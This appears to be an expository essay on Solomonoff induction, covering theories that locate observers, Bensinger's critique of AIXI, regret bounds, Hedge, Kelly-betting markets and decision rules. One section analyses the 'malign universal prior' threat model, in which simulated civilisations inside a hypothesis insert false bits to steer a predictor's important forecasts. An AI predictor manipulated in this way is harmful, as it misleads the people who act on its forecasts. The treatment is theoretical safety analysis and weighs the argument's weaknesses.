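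Hutter therefore describes a complete theory as a pair of programs. Program $q$ generates a universe, and program $s$ extracts from it what one observer sees. He uses a camera as the observer, to avoid arguments about how to model people. The camera may sit on a robot, but the robot's movements enter the theory only through the pictures. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, his rule selects the one with the smallest

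$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s).$$

For theories that involve chance, he adds a third term, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the pair gave to the observations.

He estimates that an address takes about 111 bits. Picking out the Sun from a list of all the stars that have ever existed, sorted by date of creation, takes about 75 bits, picking out the Earth takes 3 more, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes another 33. He guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. The address is then less than one per cent of the total, which is why he thinks it worth accepting a huge universe in return for simpler laws. His estimate leaves out the instructions for recognising a star or a person in the raw output of a simulation, which could easily take more bits than the address.

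Because Hutter's rule selects one pair, it has the same weakness as predicting from the shortest program alone instead of the mixture. Suppose the second universe contains 1,024 cameras with identical recordings so far, each with a 100-bit address. Their programs have a total weight of $2^{10} \times 2^{-550} = 2^{-540}$. If three quarters of these cameras are about to record a 1, this group of programs assigns a probability of 3/4 to a 1. Hutter's rule needs some way to break the tie, and then it predicts a single outcome. Near the end of the paper, he mentions that weighting all the fitting theories by length avoids such problems.

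He also offers a proof of Occam's razor, which assumes that we live in a randomly chosen computable universe. He simplifies the proof by letting the observer see the whole universe, so it does not show how the length of an address should count.

### Müller's observer states

Müller (2017), *Law without law*, starts with the observer and does not assume that a universe exists. An observer's state is a finite string of bits $x$, containing everything the observer currently perceives and remembers, consciously or not. The next state is either $x0$ or $x1$, and the universal predictor, rescaled so that its forecasts add up to one, gives the chance of each. These chances depend on the reference machine, and Müller, a physicist, concluded that nobody can remove this dependence. He therefore counts as predictions of the theory only the statements that hold for every universal machine.

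Solomonoff induction uses the formula's result as a forecast. Müller uses the same formula but postulates that the result is the actual chance of what happens next. In his example, when an insect crawls over the edge of a table, there is a high chance that its next state will be falling, even though the insect has no beliefs about probabilities.

An external world then follows as a theorem. For any computable measure $\mu$, with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the chances for the observer's next bit converge to those given by $\mu$. Some program generates $\mu$ by running a long computation and occasionally printing a bit. The observer can treat that computation as an external world, and Müller calls the rule that reads the observer's state from it a "locator function". In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) state the result for a computable world and a computable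 pointer that tracks one string of bits inside it.

For a world and pointer that take 550 bits to describe, the theorem guarantees a probability of only $2^{-550}$, which is weaker than the phrase "emergence of a world" suggests. The guarantee is higher for simpler worlds, but Müller does not know whether the chances converge to some computable measure with probability one. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) acknowledges that an observer in this version of the theory never forgets anything, because each state contains all the earlier ones.

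Müller's main application is the problem of *Boltzmann brains*. In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations would occasionally assemble a brain with false memories, and such brains could vastly outnumber ordinary observers. If you count observers, you should expect to be a Boltzmann brain and to disintegrate shortly. In Müller's theory, a continuation is likely if it is compressible given the observer's present state, regardless of how many observers of each kind exist. Ordinary life is far more compressible than sudden chaos, so it is the more likely continuation.

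The number of fluctuations makes so little difference here because a program must also locate the record. A program that reads its bits from a randomly chosen fluctuation reproduces a given record of $n$ bits with a probability of about $2^{-n}$, no better than the fair coin. A locator that searches for the fluctuations containing that record must include the record itself, which again takes $n$ bits. So fluctuations get little weight however many there are, for the same reason that Hutter's string of counting numbers makes a poor theory.

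In an exchange with Müller, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen objects that a Boltzmann brain's state could contain traces of the chaos around it, such as damage to its outer layers, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller answers that in nearly all fluctuations the brain and its surroundings are statistically independent, so the brain's state contains almost no information about what comes next. That seems right for typical fluctuations. Müller concedes that his theory, like any theory with observers, includes states with misleading conscious contents.

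McQueen also asks what the theory's chances refer to. If a self moves from state to state, the theory includes something like souls. If there are only states, it is unclear who makes the transition, especially when a person splits into two. Müller replies that "what will happen to me next?" is a basic question that needs no theory of the self, just as physicists use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean. But physicists can check quantum probabilities in shared experiments, and Müller himself says that outsiders cannot check his theory's predictions about duplicated people. Solomonoff induction avoids this difficulty as a forecasting method because it does not specify who has the experiences.

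### Bensinger's objection

A locator places the camera in the world, but not the predictor. Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that this is a basic flaw. He calls the method *Cartesian*, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, because its hypotheses describe a source of data but never represent the forecasting itself as a physical process in the same world.

Bensinger gives three signs of the flaw in Hutter's agent AIXI: it behaves as if it were immortal, it has preferences only about its own inputs, and it does not account for the benefits of improving its hardware. In his best-known illustration, AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. He concedes in *The Problem with AIXI* that listing these signs had done little to show that the problem is deep.

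In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a fictional defender of AIXI replies that learning from rewards and Solomonoff induction are separate issues, and that people also struggle to predict the effects of changes to themselves that they have never tried. Bensinger's own character agrees "to some extent". The distinction between the two issues matters here because a predictor that takes no actions has no preferences to misdirect and no hardware upgrades to pass up. The remaining question is what it predicts when an anvil is about to hit the camera.

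The theories above treat the end of a stream differently. Hutter adds endless zeros to the record of an observer with a finite lifetime. Müller accepts that in his theory the observer's states never end, and calls the consequence "subjective immortality". The universal mixture without rescaling does give some probability to the stream stopping.

Suppose one locator reads the voltage at the camera's sensor, and another prints the frames that the camera transmits. Both print the same bits until the anvil lands. Afterwards the first prints whatever a crushed sensor gives, perhaps zeros for ever, and the second prints nothing. Recordings made before the impact fit both equally well, so the forecast depends on their prior weights. A defender can reply that any learner's forecast depends on its priors when it faces something new, and that "black from now on" is a computable continuation. The camera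 may also have filmed other cameras being destroyed.

The defender has the better case here, because the mixture includes worlds in which physical damage changes the stream. Bensinger is still right that the ideal predictor cannot appear in any of its own hypotheses, since every hypothesis is a program and no program computes the predictor. This hardly matters for a camera in a street, but it matters more if the forecasts affect what the camera sees, or if the predictor is part of an agent that has to model its own actions.

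Researchers call the search for a method without this gap *naturalized induction*. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed a formal theory of it, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy discusses in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022). The theory builds on their earlier work on learning in cases where the true environment may not be among the hypotheses.

### Agents inside a hypothesis

If programs can simulate universes, some of those universes contain intelligent life. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this makes the universal prior dangerous to rely on. Mark Xu explained the argument at greater length in 2020, calling the prior "malign".

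The argument imagines a civilisation in a universe with simple laws. Its members work out that people elsewhere may use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. By simulating other universes, they obtain the stream that such people are feeding to their predictor, and they copy it out at a place in their own universe with a very short address. The program consisting of their laws and that address then reproduces our camera's recording. When a forecast matters enough, they write a false bit that suits their purposes.

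This program need not be longer than the honest one, which simulates our universe and locates the camera, because the civilisation has an advantage that *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* calls an "anthropic update". Its members can use the fact that someone is feeding the string to a Solomonoff predictor with a particular prior. Solomonoff induction cannot make this update on its own. The honest program needs bits to pick the camera out from everything else in its universe, while the civilisation can ignore every stream that nobody uses for a decision.

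A rough count shows what the argument needs. Let the honest program be the 550-bit one above. Let $a$ be the number of bits needed to describe the civilisation's universe and the place where it writes, and let $2^{-z}$ be the fraction of the universal prior that belongs to streams worth influencing. Suppose the civilisation picks one of those streams at random, in proportion to its prior weight. It picks ours with probability $2^{-550}/2^{-z}$, so the weight of its copy of our stream is

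$$2^{-a} \times 2^{-(550 - z)} = 2^{-(550 + a - z)}.$$

This is more than the honest program's weight if $z$ is greater than $a$. With $a = 370$ and $z = 420$, the manipulated copy has $2^{50}$ times the honest program's weight. With $z = 320$, it has $2^{-50}$ times that weight. The civilisation's own universe may also contain streams worth influencing, so $z$ can exceed $a$ only if the addresses of those streams together have less weight than the address of the place where the civilisation writes. The argument therefore depends on how many bits an address takes, as Hutter's did.

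### Whose strategies these are

The members of this civilisation have aims and choose among options, so a game theorist could write down a strategy set for them. But their choices are computed inside one hypothesis, and the bits of its program determine everything they do. The predictor has no strategy set, so it does not decide whether to trust them and cannot respond to a threat.

The program's weight also depends only on its length and its fit to the observations. A program of the same length that prints the same bits but simulates no agents has the same weight at every step, so the agents' desire to influence a forecast adds nothing to the weight. Their intelligence matters because it explains how a short program about one universe could match a recording made in another, which would otherwise be a coincidence.

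Suppose the manipulated copy has $2^{50}$ times the honest program's weight and the agents now write a false bit. Ignoring other programs, the mixture gives the true bit a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so its log loss when that bit arrives is about 50 bits. The manipulated program's weight then falls to zero permanently, and the honest program determines the mixture's later predictions.

Dominance limits how often this can happen. The honest program has a weight of $2^{-550}$, so the total log loss on the camera's stream cannot exceed 550 bits, whatever other programs are on the list. That allows at most 11 losses of 50 bits, and at most 550 occasions on which the mixture gives the observed bit a probability of one half or less. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives the general limit for deterministic computable sequences, where the number of wrong predictions is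 at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. But the limit covers only the total, so the agents could save their false bits for the forecasts that matter most, and the limit would not protect someone who stakes something irreplaceable on one of them.

### Does the argument succeed?

The argument shows that the universal mixture gives some weight to such programs, since it gives weight to every program that fits, but not that they ever have most of the weight. That requires $z$ to exceed $a$, and nobody knows either number. The civilisation would also need enough computing power to simulate other universes accurately, and universes with that much computing power may have longer descriptions. The civilisation would have to guess which reference machine the predictor uses. Different civilisations might also want different false bits, and their influence would then partly cancel out.

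A more serious objection is that no computable universe contains an exact Solomonoff predictor, so a civilisation that simulates only computable universes will never find one to influence. It would have to target approximations, which could also be vulnerable. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that the problem also arises for any convolutional neural network large enough to simulate Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that can carry out any computation. But an approximation with a realistic time limit would discard a program that must simulate a civilisation's history before printing its first bit. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to the ideal definition than to anything people could run.

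The same post suggests a remedy, a naturalized version of Solomonoff induction that makes the anthropic update itself. Such a predictor would give prior weight only to streams that someone feeds to a predictor, so $z$ in the count above would be close to zero and the civilisation would lose its advantage. But defining that prior requires saying what makes a physical thing a predictor, which is the part Bensinger found missing. The post also warns that a naturalized predictor would face a new problem, "simulation warfare". A predictor that tries to locate itself in the world has to consider that it may be in a simulation, and agents with enough computing power could run many simulations of it to change its conclusion about where it is.

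## A pool of forecasters weighted by their records

In every case so far, the programs that forecast well ended up with most of the weight. A program's posterior weight is an exact record of its past forecasts, so people are right in one sense to describe Solomonoff induction as a contest that rewards successful programs. But the record counts only the probabilities that the program gave to the symbols that arrived, and "success" usually means something else.

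### Weight as a record of losses

Treat each hypothesis on the list as a forecaster who announces a probability for the next bit. Its log loss on that bit, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Adding up the losses over a stream $x$ gives

$$L_i(x) = \sum_t -\log_2 \mu_i(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = -\log_2 \prod_t \mu_i(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = -\log_2 \mu_i(x).$$

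So the likelihood $\mu_i(x)$ is $2^{-L_i(x)}$, and the posterior weight is

$$w_i(x) = \frac{w_i\, 2^{-L_i(x)}}{\sum_j w_j\, 2^{-L_j(x)}}.$$

Each bit of loss halves a forecaster's weight before rescaling. A prior weight of $2^{-k}$ has the same effect as $k$ bits of loss before the first symbol, so a forecaster with a long description starts with less weight but can make up the difference with good forecasts.

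Measured in bits, the limit that dominance sets on the mixture's own total loss, $L_\xi(x) = -\log_2 \xi(x)$, is

$$L_\xi(x) \;\le\; L_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The difference $L_\xi - L_i$ is the mixture's *regret* against forecaster $i$. With 1,024 forecasters of equal prior weight, the regret against the best of them never exceeds 10 bits, however long the stream is.

Unlike Solomonoff's 1978 theorem, the regret bound doesn't assume that the observations are drawn from a probability distribution, so it holds even for a sequence that an opponent picks to make the forecasts inaccurate.

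### The same update in four fields

The update rule for posterior weights is one instance of a general formula:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{factor}}{\text{average factor}}.$$

Computer scientists, biologists and economists use the same formula with different quantities in it.

| Setting | Share | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | posterior weight | probability given to the observed symbol |
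| Aggregating algorithm and Hedge | weight of an expert | $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ |
| Replicator equation | fraction of a population | fitness |
| Market of Kelly bettors | fraction of total wealth | probability given to the event that occurred |

The second row comes from the theory of *prediction with expert advice*, in which a learner combines the forecasts of several experts and tries to do nearly as well as the best one. The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk's *aggregating algorithm*, which works with many loss functions, weights each expert by $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the expert's total loss and the *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how strongly losses affect the weights. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability and $\eta = 1$, then $e^{-L}$ is the likelihood and the weights are posterior weights. According to *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian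 Updating* (2014), Vovk pointed out that his algorithm reduces to a Bayesian mixture in this case.

Other losses can have a constant limit on the regret if they have a geometric property called *mixability*. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) states that no strategy can guarantee such a limit for losses that are not mixable.

*Hedge*, due to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, uses the same exponential weights for any losses between 0 and 1. Its learner can follow one expert at random, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight, so its expected loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, show what this costs. They compare the average loss with the *mix loss*,

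$$m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_k w_{t,k}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,k}},$$

where $\ell_{t,k}$ is the loss of expert $k$ in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds with $K$ experts, the total mix loss exceeds the best expert's loss by at most $(\ln K)/\eta$, by the same argument as for the regret bound. The average loss can exceed the mix loss by up to $\eta/8$ in each round. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two terms limits the regret to $\sqrt{T \ln K / 2}$. For two experts, this is about 1.9 after ten rounds and 18.6 after a thousand. Under log loss with $\eta = 1$, the mix loss *is* the mixture's loss, so there is no second term and the limit stays constant.

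The *replicator equation* is a basic model of natural selection. In its discrete form, a type that makes up a fraction $x_i$ of the population and has fitness $f_i$ makes up $x_i f_i / \bar f$ of the next generation, where $\bar f$ is the average fitness. Two researchers independently noticed in 2009 that this is Bayes' theorem with fitness as the likelihood (Harper, *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*; Shalizi, *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*).

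### Bettors whose wealth is a posterior

The best case for reading weights as rewards comes from betting. A *Kelly bettor* stakes whatever fraction of their wealth maximises the expected logarithm of that wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which such bettors trade a contract that pays 1 if an event occurs. It assumes that bettors do not try to learn from the price or influence it. The price at which purchases and sales match is then the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If a bettor gave the event probability $p_i$ when the price was $p$, their wealth is multiplied by $p_i/p$ if the event occurs and by $(1-p_i)/(1-p)$ if it does not, which is the update rule for posterior weights.

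Suppose A and B start with equal wealth. A gives rain a probability of 0.45 and B gives it 0.95, so the price of the contract is 0.70. B stakes 83 per cent of their wealth on rain, and A stakes 36 per cent of theirs against it. If it rains, B's share of the total wealth rises from 50 to 68 per cent. If it stays dry, B's share falls to 8 per cent.

The regret bound has a simple proof in this market. After $T$ rounds, bettor $i$ has wealth $w_i\, e^{L - L_i}$, where $L$ is the log loss of the market price and $L_i$ is the bettor's own, both in natural logarithms. The bettors' total wealth is always 1, so bettor $i$ has at most 1, which gives $L - L_i \le \ln(1/w_i)$.

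Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 bettors with fixed beliefs. After an event occurred in 10 of 15 trials, the distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior. Since the bettors' beliefs never changed, the price improved only because money moved to the more accurate bettors.

Whether wealth matches a Bayesian posterior depends on the betting rule. When the simulated bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread than the posterior, and the price reacted more strongly to recent events. A posterior weight therefore measures success at one particular game, in which players stake the full Kelly amount to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth.

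### Traders in logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, also uses a market, but it does not turn wealth into a posterior. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability is the price of a contract that pays 1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs that read the prices and output trades.

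A Kelly bettor always has a probability for the event being traded, but a trader in this market can trade a statement without assigning it a probability. For example, a trader might use only the rule that the prices of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and buy both whenever the total is lower. This trader can make money, but Bayes' theorem cannot give it a posterior weight because it assigns no likelihood to the outcomes.

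Each day the algorithm combines the trades of a growing list of traders, limiting how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the combined trades can make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. These prices are not an average of the traders' beliefs either. The algorithm guarantees that no trader implementable by a reasonably fast program will make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

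Terms such as "performance" fit these traders better than they fit the hypotheses in a mixture, because the traders take positions and make gains or losses, but the output is still only a list of probabilities.

### Six rainy days in ten

Outside the market, A and B each carry an umbrella on any day when they forecast a probability of rain above 0.5. Over ten days, six of them rainy, A never carries one and is right on the four dry days, while B always carries one and is right on the six rainy days.

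The likelihoods favour A:

$$\frac{0.45^6 \times 0.55^4}{0.95^6 \times 0.05^4} \approx 165.$$

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right umbrella choices | 4 | 6 |
| Log loss on each rainy day | 1.15 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Log loss on each dry day | 0.86 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Total log loss | 10.36 bits | 17.73 bits |
| Posterior weight, from equal priors | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| Hedge weight, from wrong choices, $\eta = 1$ | 0.119 | 0.881 |

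B does better on every rainy day but loses 17.3 bits on the four dry days, because it had forecast rain as almost certain. The umbrella payoff doesn't reflect this overconfidence, since a forecast of 0.51 would have led to the same choices.

Hedge can use the payoffs directly. If each wrong choice counts as a loss of 1, A's total loss is 6 and B's is 4. B's weight is then $e^{2\eta}$ times A's, or about 7.4 times when the learning rate $\eta$ is 1. De Rooij and colleagues derive a learning rate of about 0.74 for ten rounds and two experts, which makes B's weight about 4.4 times A's.

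On the eleventh day, the Bayesian mixture gives rain a probability of 0.453, so someone who follows it leaves the umbrella at home. Someone who picks an expert at random using the Hedge weights for $\eta = 1$, and follows that expert, carries it with probability 0.88. If it keeps raining on six days in ten, the mixture's forecast settles at 0.45, and the person following it keeps making the wrong choice on most days.

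Now suppose the payoffs change so that getting soaked is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. It then makes sense to carry one whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25. A and B both carry an umbrella every day and do equally well, so Hedge gives them equal weights. The posterior still favours A by 165 to 1, because payoffs do not appear in its calculation.

A defender of the performance reading can fairly object that both forecasters were poor. If the pool had included a forecaster who always gave 0.6, and it rained each day independently with that probability, the mixture's forecast would have converged to 0.6 and led to the right choice under both sets of payoffs. When the true source is on the list, the weight eventually goes to hypotheses that forecast as well as the source, and accurate forecasts are useful whatever the payoffs. The objection is therefore correct in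 the long run for a list that includes the true source, though even then the payoffs do not affect the weights.

### Selection without variation or copying

The comparison with evolution has a similar limit. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". Nothing mutates, so a hypothesis with no prior weight can never enter the mixture. The universal mixture doesn't need mutation because it includes every variant from the start.

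A program's weight is only the number that multiplies its forecast in the mixture. A larger weight doesn't mean more copies of the program, the way a larger share of a population means more organisms. The program prints the same output whether its weight is 0.99 or 0.01, and it gets no extra computing time or other reward for having been right.

The replicator equation also covers cases that Bayes' theorem does not. Suppose aggressive animals do well among peaceful ones but badly among other aggressive ones. Their fitness is *frequency-dependent*. It falls as they spread, and the population can settle at a stable mixture of both types. The likelihood of a hypothesis, however, does not depend on the weights of the others, so the ratio between two posterior weights depends only on the two hypotheses' priors and records. Harper therefore treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator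 equation.

*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) warns against reading too much into the shared formula. The replicator equation describes any proportional growth in which the shares add up to one, and many systems of this kind have nothing to do with inference.

In some evolutionary models, players use Bayes' theorem to work out an opponent's strategy, and selection then acts on the players. In others, the changing population shares are themselves the Bayesian update, and no individual reasons. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) draws this distinction and builds a model of the second kind. Solomonoff induction resembles that kind because updating changes the hypotheses' weights in the mixture, and the hypotheses do not respond to it.

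### Beliefs about the source, or a way to combine forecasters

The regret bound suggests a different way to understand the weights. On the usual Bayesian view, a weight is a degree of belief that a hypothesis describes the source. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) contrasts this with an *aggregating* view, on which the weights are just a way to combine forecasters, which need to be right only about the next symbol.

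Solomonoff had in mind both literal hypotheses about the source and mere forecasters. One of his 1964 proposals was to predict with a weighted mean over "all possible probability evaluation methods", which are forecasters. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use this distinction to interpret the leak in semimeasures in two ways. The leak is a chance that the sequence ends if the semimeasure is a literal hypothesis about the source, or a failure to give complete forecasts if it is only a forecaster.

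Sterkenburg illustrates the aggregating view with a pool of coins, one for each possible bias, and a source in which each bit depends on the one before. Every hypothesis in the pool is false, so the belief view gives no reason to expect good forecasts. But a coin whose bias matches the long-run frequency of 1s may predict fairly well, and the regret bound applies to a suitable mixture over such a pool. The bound depends only on the probabilities the forecasters announce. As *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) notes, the experts need not follow any prediction strategy.

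A believer updates by Bayes' theorem because that is how evidence should change beliefs, while someone who takes the aggregating view uses the same rule because it yields the regret bound for log loss. Sterkenburg points out that other losses require other rules and may not allow a comparable guarantee. Someone who takes the aggregating view but cares about umbrella decisions therefore has no reason to use posterior weights, and Hedge is the better choice.

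The mixture can also do worse than a plain average of the forecasts, as the rain example shows. Starting from equal weights, its total log loss over the ten days is 11.35 bits, which is 0.99 bits more than A's and just within the guaranteed limit of 1 bit. Always forecasting the plain average, 0.70, regardless of the records, would have lost only 10.04 bits, less than either forecaster. A's and B's forecasts lie on opposite sides of the true frequency, so averaging them cancels part of their errors. Shalizi points out that when all the models are wrong, diversity among them can be as valuable as a lower average error. Bayesian updating gradually discards that diversity because it is designed to match the best single member of the pool, not the best combination.

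The universal mixture has a partial remedy. If A and B are computable forecasters, then "always average A and B equally" is also a computable forecaster, so it is on the list too. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the combination by at most the number of bits it takes to describe the combination.

### Streams that no algorithm can produce

The aggregating view is most useful when the source is not computable. The universal mixture may forecast such a source badly, but no computable forecaster can beat its total log loss by more than a constant. Sterkenburg compares this guarantee to the work of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who tried to justify induction by arguing that it succeeds whenever any method can.

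*Chaitin's constant* is the probability that a certain kind of universal machine eventually halts when coin flips supply its program. No algorithm can compute all of the constant's binary digits. A fair coin is a wrong description of their source, because the digits are fixed, but no computable forecaster can predict them better than the coin by more than a constant number of bits. The mixture, like the fair coin, loses about one bit per digit.

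Now suppose the stream contains each digit twice in a row. A forecaster that gives even odds on the first copy and then predicts a repeat is computable, so the mixture learns to predict the repeats, and its average loss falls to half a bit per symbol. The mixture can therefore use a pattern that links two uncomputable sequences, even though it can't compute either one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, proposed a harder case. Let BB($n$) be the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with $n$ states can run before halting, starting from a blank tape. This *Busy Beaver* function grows faster than any computable function. Dai's stream consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. Dai argues that during the long runs of ones, the probability Solomonoff induction gives to another 0 ever appearing gets arbitrarily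 close to zero, because "only 1s from now on" is a computable continuation that fits better and better. A human mathematician who suspects what the sequence is would correctly keep that probability above some fixed level.

This does not contradict the regret bound, which concerns forecasts of the next bit. Suppose the mathematician makes such forecasts too, and after $m$ ones in a row gives probability $1/(m+2)$ that the next bit is 0. Under her forecasts, a run of $N$ ones has probability $1/(N+1)$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows, so she is certain that another 0 will come. Her rule is computable, so it is on the list, and the mixture can never lose more than a constant number of bits relative to her.

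The mixture does far better than the mathematician. Her loss on the $n$-th run and the zero after it is about $2 \log_2 \text{BB}(n)$ bits, which also outgrows every computable function. A program that contains a description of the $n$-state machine with the longest run can simulate it, use its running time to find all the smaller Busy Beaver numbers, and print the whole stream up to the $n$-th zero. The program's length is a small multiple of $n \log n$ bits, so the mixture's total loss up to that point is at most about that size. The mathematician's rule gets almost no posterior weight, although it is right about the question Dai asked. She could lose less with a cleverer rule, but any computable rule would also be on the list.

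On the aggregating view, the mixture passes the test because its guarantee about forecasts of the next bit holds. Dai's example still counts against treating the mixture's weights as beliefs. The programs with the best records can be wrong about whether something will ever happen, because no finite stretch of 1s can show that another 0 will never come. The log loss never includes a penalty for that mistake. If someone who knew the answer inserted a "yes" into the stream at the start of every run, the mixture would soon forecast the next "yes" with near certainty.

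## A bet on coin tosses: adding a decision rule

Log loss is almost the same for a forecast of 0.5 and one of 0.500001, but the difference can decide whether a bet looks worth accepting. A participant in the discussion under the LessWrong forum post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* illustrated this problem with a fair coin. Before every toss, a Solomonoff inductor (a predictor that uses the universal mixture) is offered a bet that wins 1 point on heads and loses 1.000001 points on tails. Accepting loses half a millionth of a point on average. The participant suspected that the inductor would accept the bet infinitely often if the tosses never stopped.

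One person replied that an inductor "has no concept of betting" and so cannot accept or refuse anything, and suggested scoring its forecasts or counting its correct predictions instead. The first participant answered that an obvious way to add the bet was to count it as taken whenever its expected value is positive. Someone else did not find this obvious and thought AIXI was the natural way to turn the method into a decision-maker.

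The definition of Solomonoff induction contains no bets, but "accept when the expected value is positive" is a reasonable decision rule, and adding it gives a definite answer to whether to accept the bet.

### How many bad bets

Let a bettor follow this rule, using forecasts that add up to one. If the forecast for heads is $p$, the expected value of the bet is

$$p - 1.000001\,(1-p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above $1.000001/2.000001 \approx 0.50000025$. The bettor therefore accepts only when the forecast is too high by more than $\varepsilon = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}$.

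The fair coin is on the list of hypotheses with some prior weight $w$, so the 1978 convergence theorem limits the total squared error in the forecasts for heads:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(p_t - \tfrac12\right)^2\right] \le \tfrac12 \ln\frac1w.$$

Every accepted bet adds at least $\varepsilon^2 = 6.25 \times 10^{-14}$ to this sum. If $N$ is the number of accepted bets, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/w)}{2\varepsilon^2} \;\approx\; 5.5 \times 10^{12}\, \log_2\frac1w.$$

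A quantity with a finite expected value is finite with probability one, so the suspicion was wrong for this bet. Even so, if the coin has a three-bit code, the limit allows nearly 17 trillion bad bets, with a total expected loss of about 8 million points. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the same argument for any source and any $\varepsilon$, and adds that the chance of exceeding the limit a hundredfold is below 1 per cent.

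A simple mixture does much better than the limit. Suppose half of the prior weight is on the fair coin and half is on a rule that forecasts heads from its frequency so far, giving $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. If the number of heads is one standard deviation above half, the frequency rule's forecast is too high by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. This error takes 4 trillion tosses to fall below the break-even point. The mixture's forecast is too high by only about $1/n$, because most of the weight has moved to the fair coin, and this error falls below the break-even point after about 4 million tosses.

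In the LessWrong discussion, the participant who proposed the bet pointed out that the theorem concerns squared errors, while a bet depends on the error itself. They argued that if the expected error shrinks like $1/n$ or more slowly, there will be infinitely many wrong bets. This does not follow when the margin is fixed. An error of exactly $1/n$, for example, stays below $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ after the four-millionth toss.

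### If the margin shrinks

The participant's argument does work for a different bet. Let the loss on tails at toss $t$ be $1 + m_t$, so that the break-even forecast is about $\tfrac12 + m_t/4$. With $m_t = 4/t$, it is roughly $\tfrac12 + 1/t$, so it approaches one half as fast as the forecasts of the two-part mixture above. The bettor then accepts whenever the number of heads is about one standard deviation or more above half. The chance of that stays near 16 per cent as $t$ grows, so with probability one the bettor accepts infinitely many bad bets.

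The average loss from accepting one of these bets also shrinks over time, to about $2/t$ points at toss $t$, so the expected total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. After a trillion tosses it is only about nine points, though it has no upper limit.

A general limit on the cost covers every sequence of small margins. An accepted bet costs, on average, about twice the distance from one half to the break-even forecast, which is less than twice the error in the forecast. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of $n$ errors is at most $\sqrt n$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the expected total cost over $n$ tosses is at most about

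$$\sqrt{2n \ln(1/w)}.$$

For a coin with a three-bit code, this is about 2,040 points in a million tosses, or 0.002 points per toss, and the average keeps falling with more tosses. The limit applies even if an opponent looks at each forecast and sets the margin just small enough for the bettor to accept. Another participant observed that no computer could be such an opponent, since no algorithm can calculate the forecasts.

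### The action of least expected loss

The rule for the coin bet is a special case of a construction that works for any set of actions. Hutter assigns a loss $\ell(x, y)$ between 0 and 1 to each combination of a symbol $x$ and an action $y$. At each step, the decision-maker takes the action with the least expected loss under the mixture:

$$y_t = \arg\min_y \sum_x \xi(x \mid x_{<t})\, \ell(x, y).$$

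The losses come from outside the mixture, and different losses can lead to a different action. Hutter's example is a choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. The table compares his losses with a rule that counts only errors, when the forecast probability of rain is 0.3.

| Losses | Action | If sunny | If rainy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter's | Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Hutter's | Sunglasses | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
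| Errors only | Umbrella | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Errors only | Sunglasses | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The umbrella is better with Hutter's losses, and the sunglasses are better with the other losses. The same is true for every forecast that puts the probability of rain between 1/8 and 1/2.

The construction assumes that the action has no effect on the stream, so carrying an umbrella must not change the weather. Under that assumption, Hutter compares the decision-maker with someone who knows the true source $\mu$ and takes the best action at every step. If the informed person's total expected loss after $n$ steps is $L_\mu$, and the total for the user of the mixture is $L_\xi$, then

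$$L_\xi - L_\mu \;\le\; 2D + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D}, \qquad D = \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The excess loss per step therefore goes to zero for any bounded losses if the source is on the list. Solomonoff encouraged Hutter to work out limits of this kind, according to the acknowledgements in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*.

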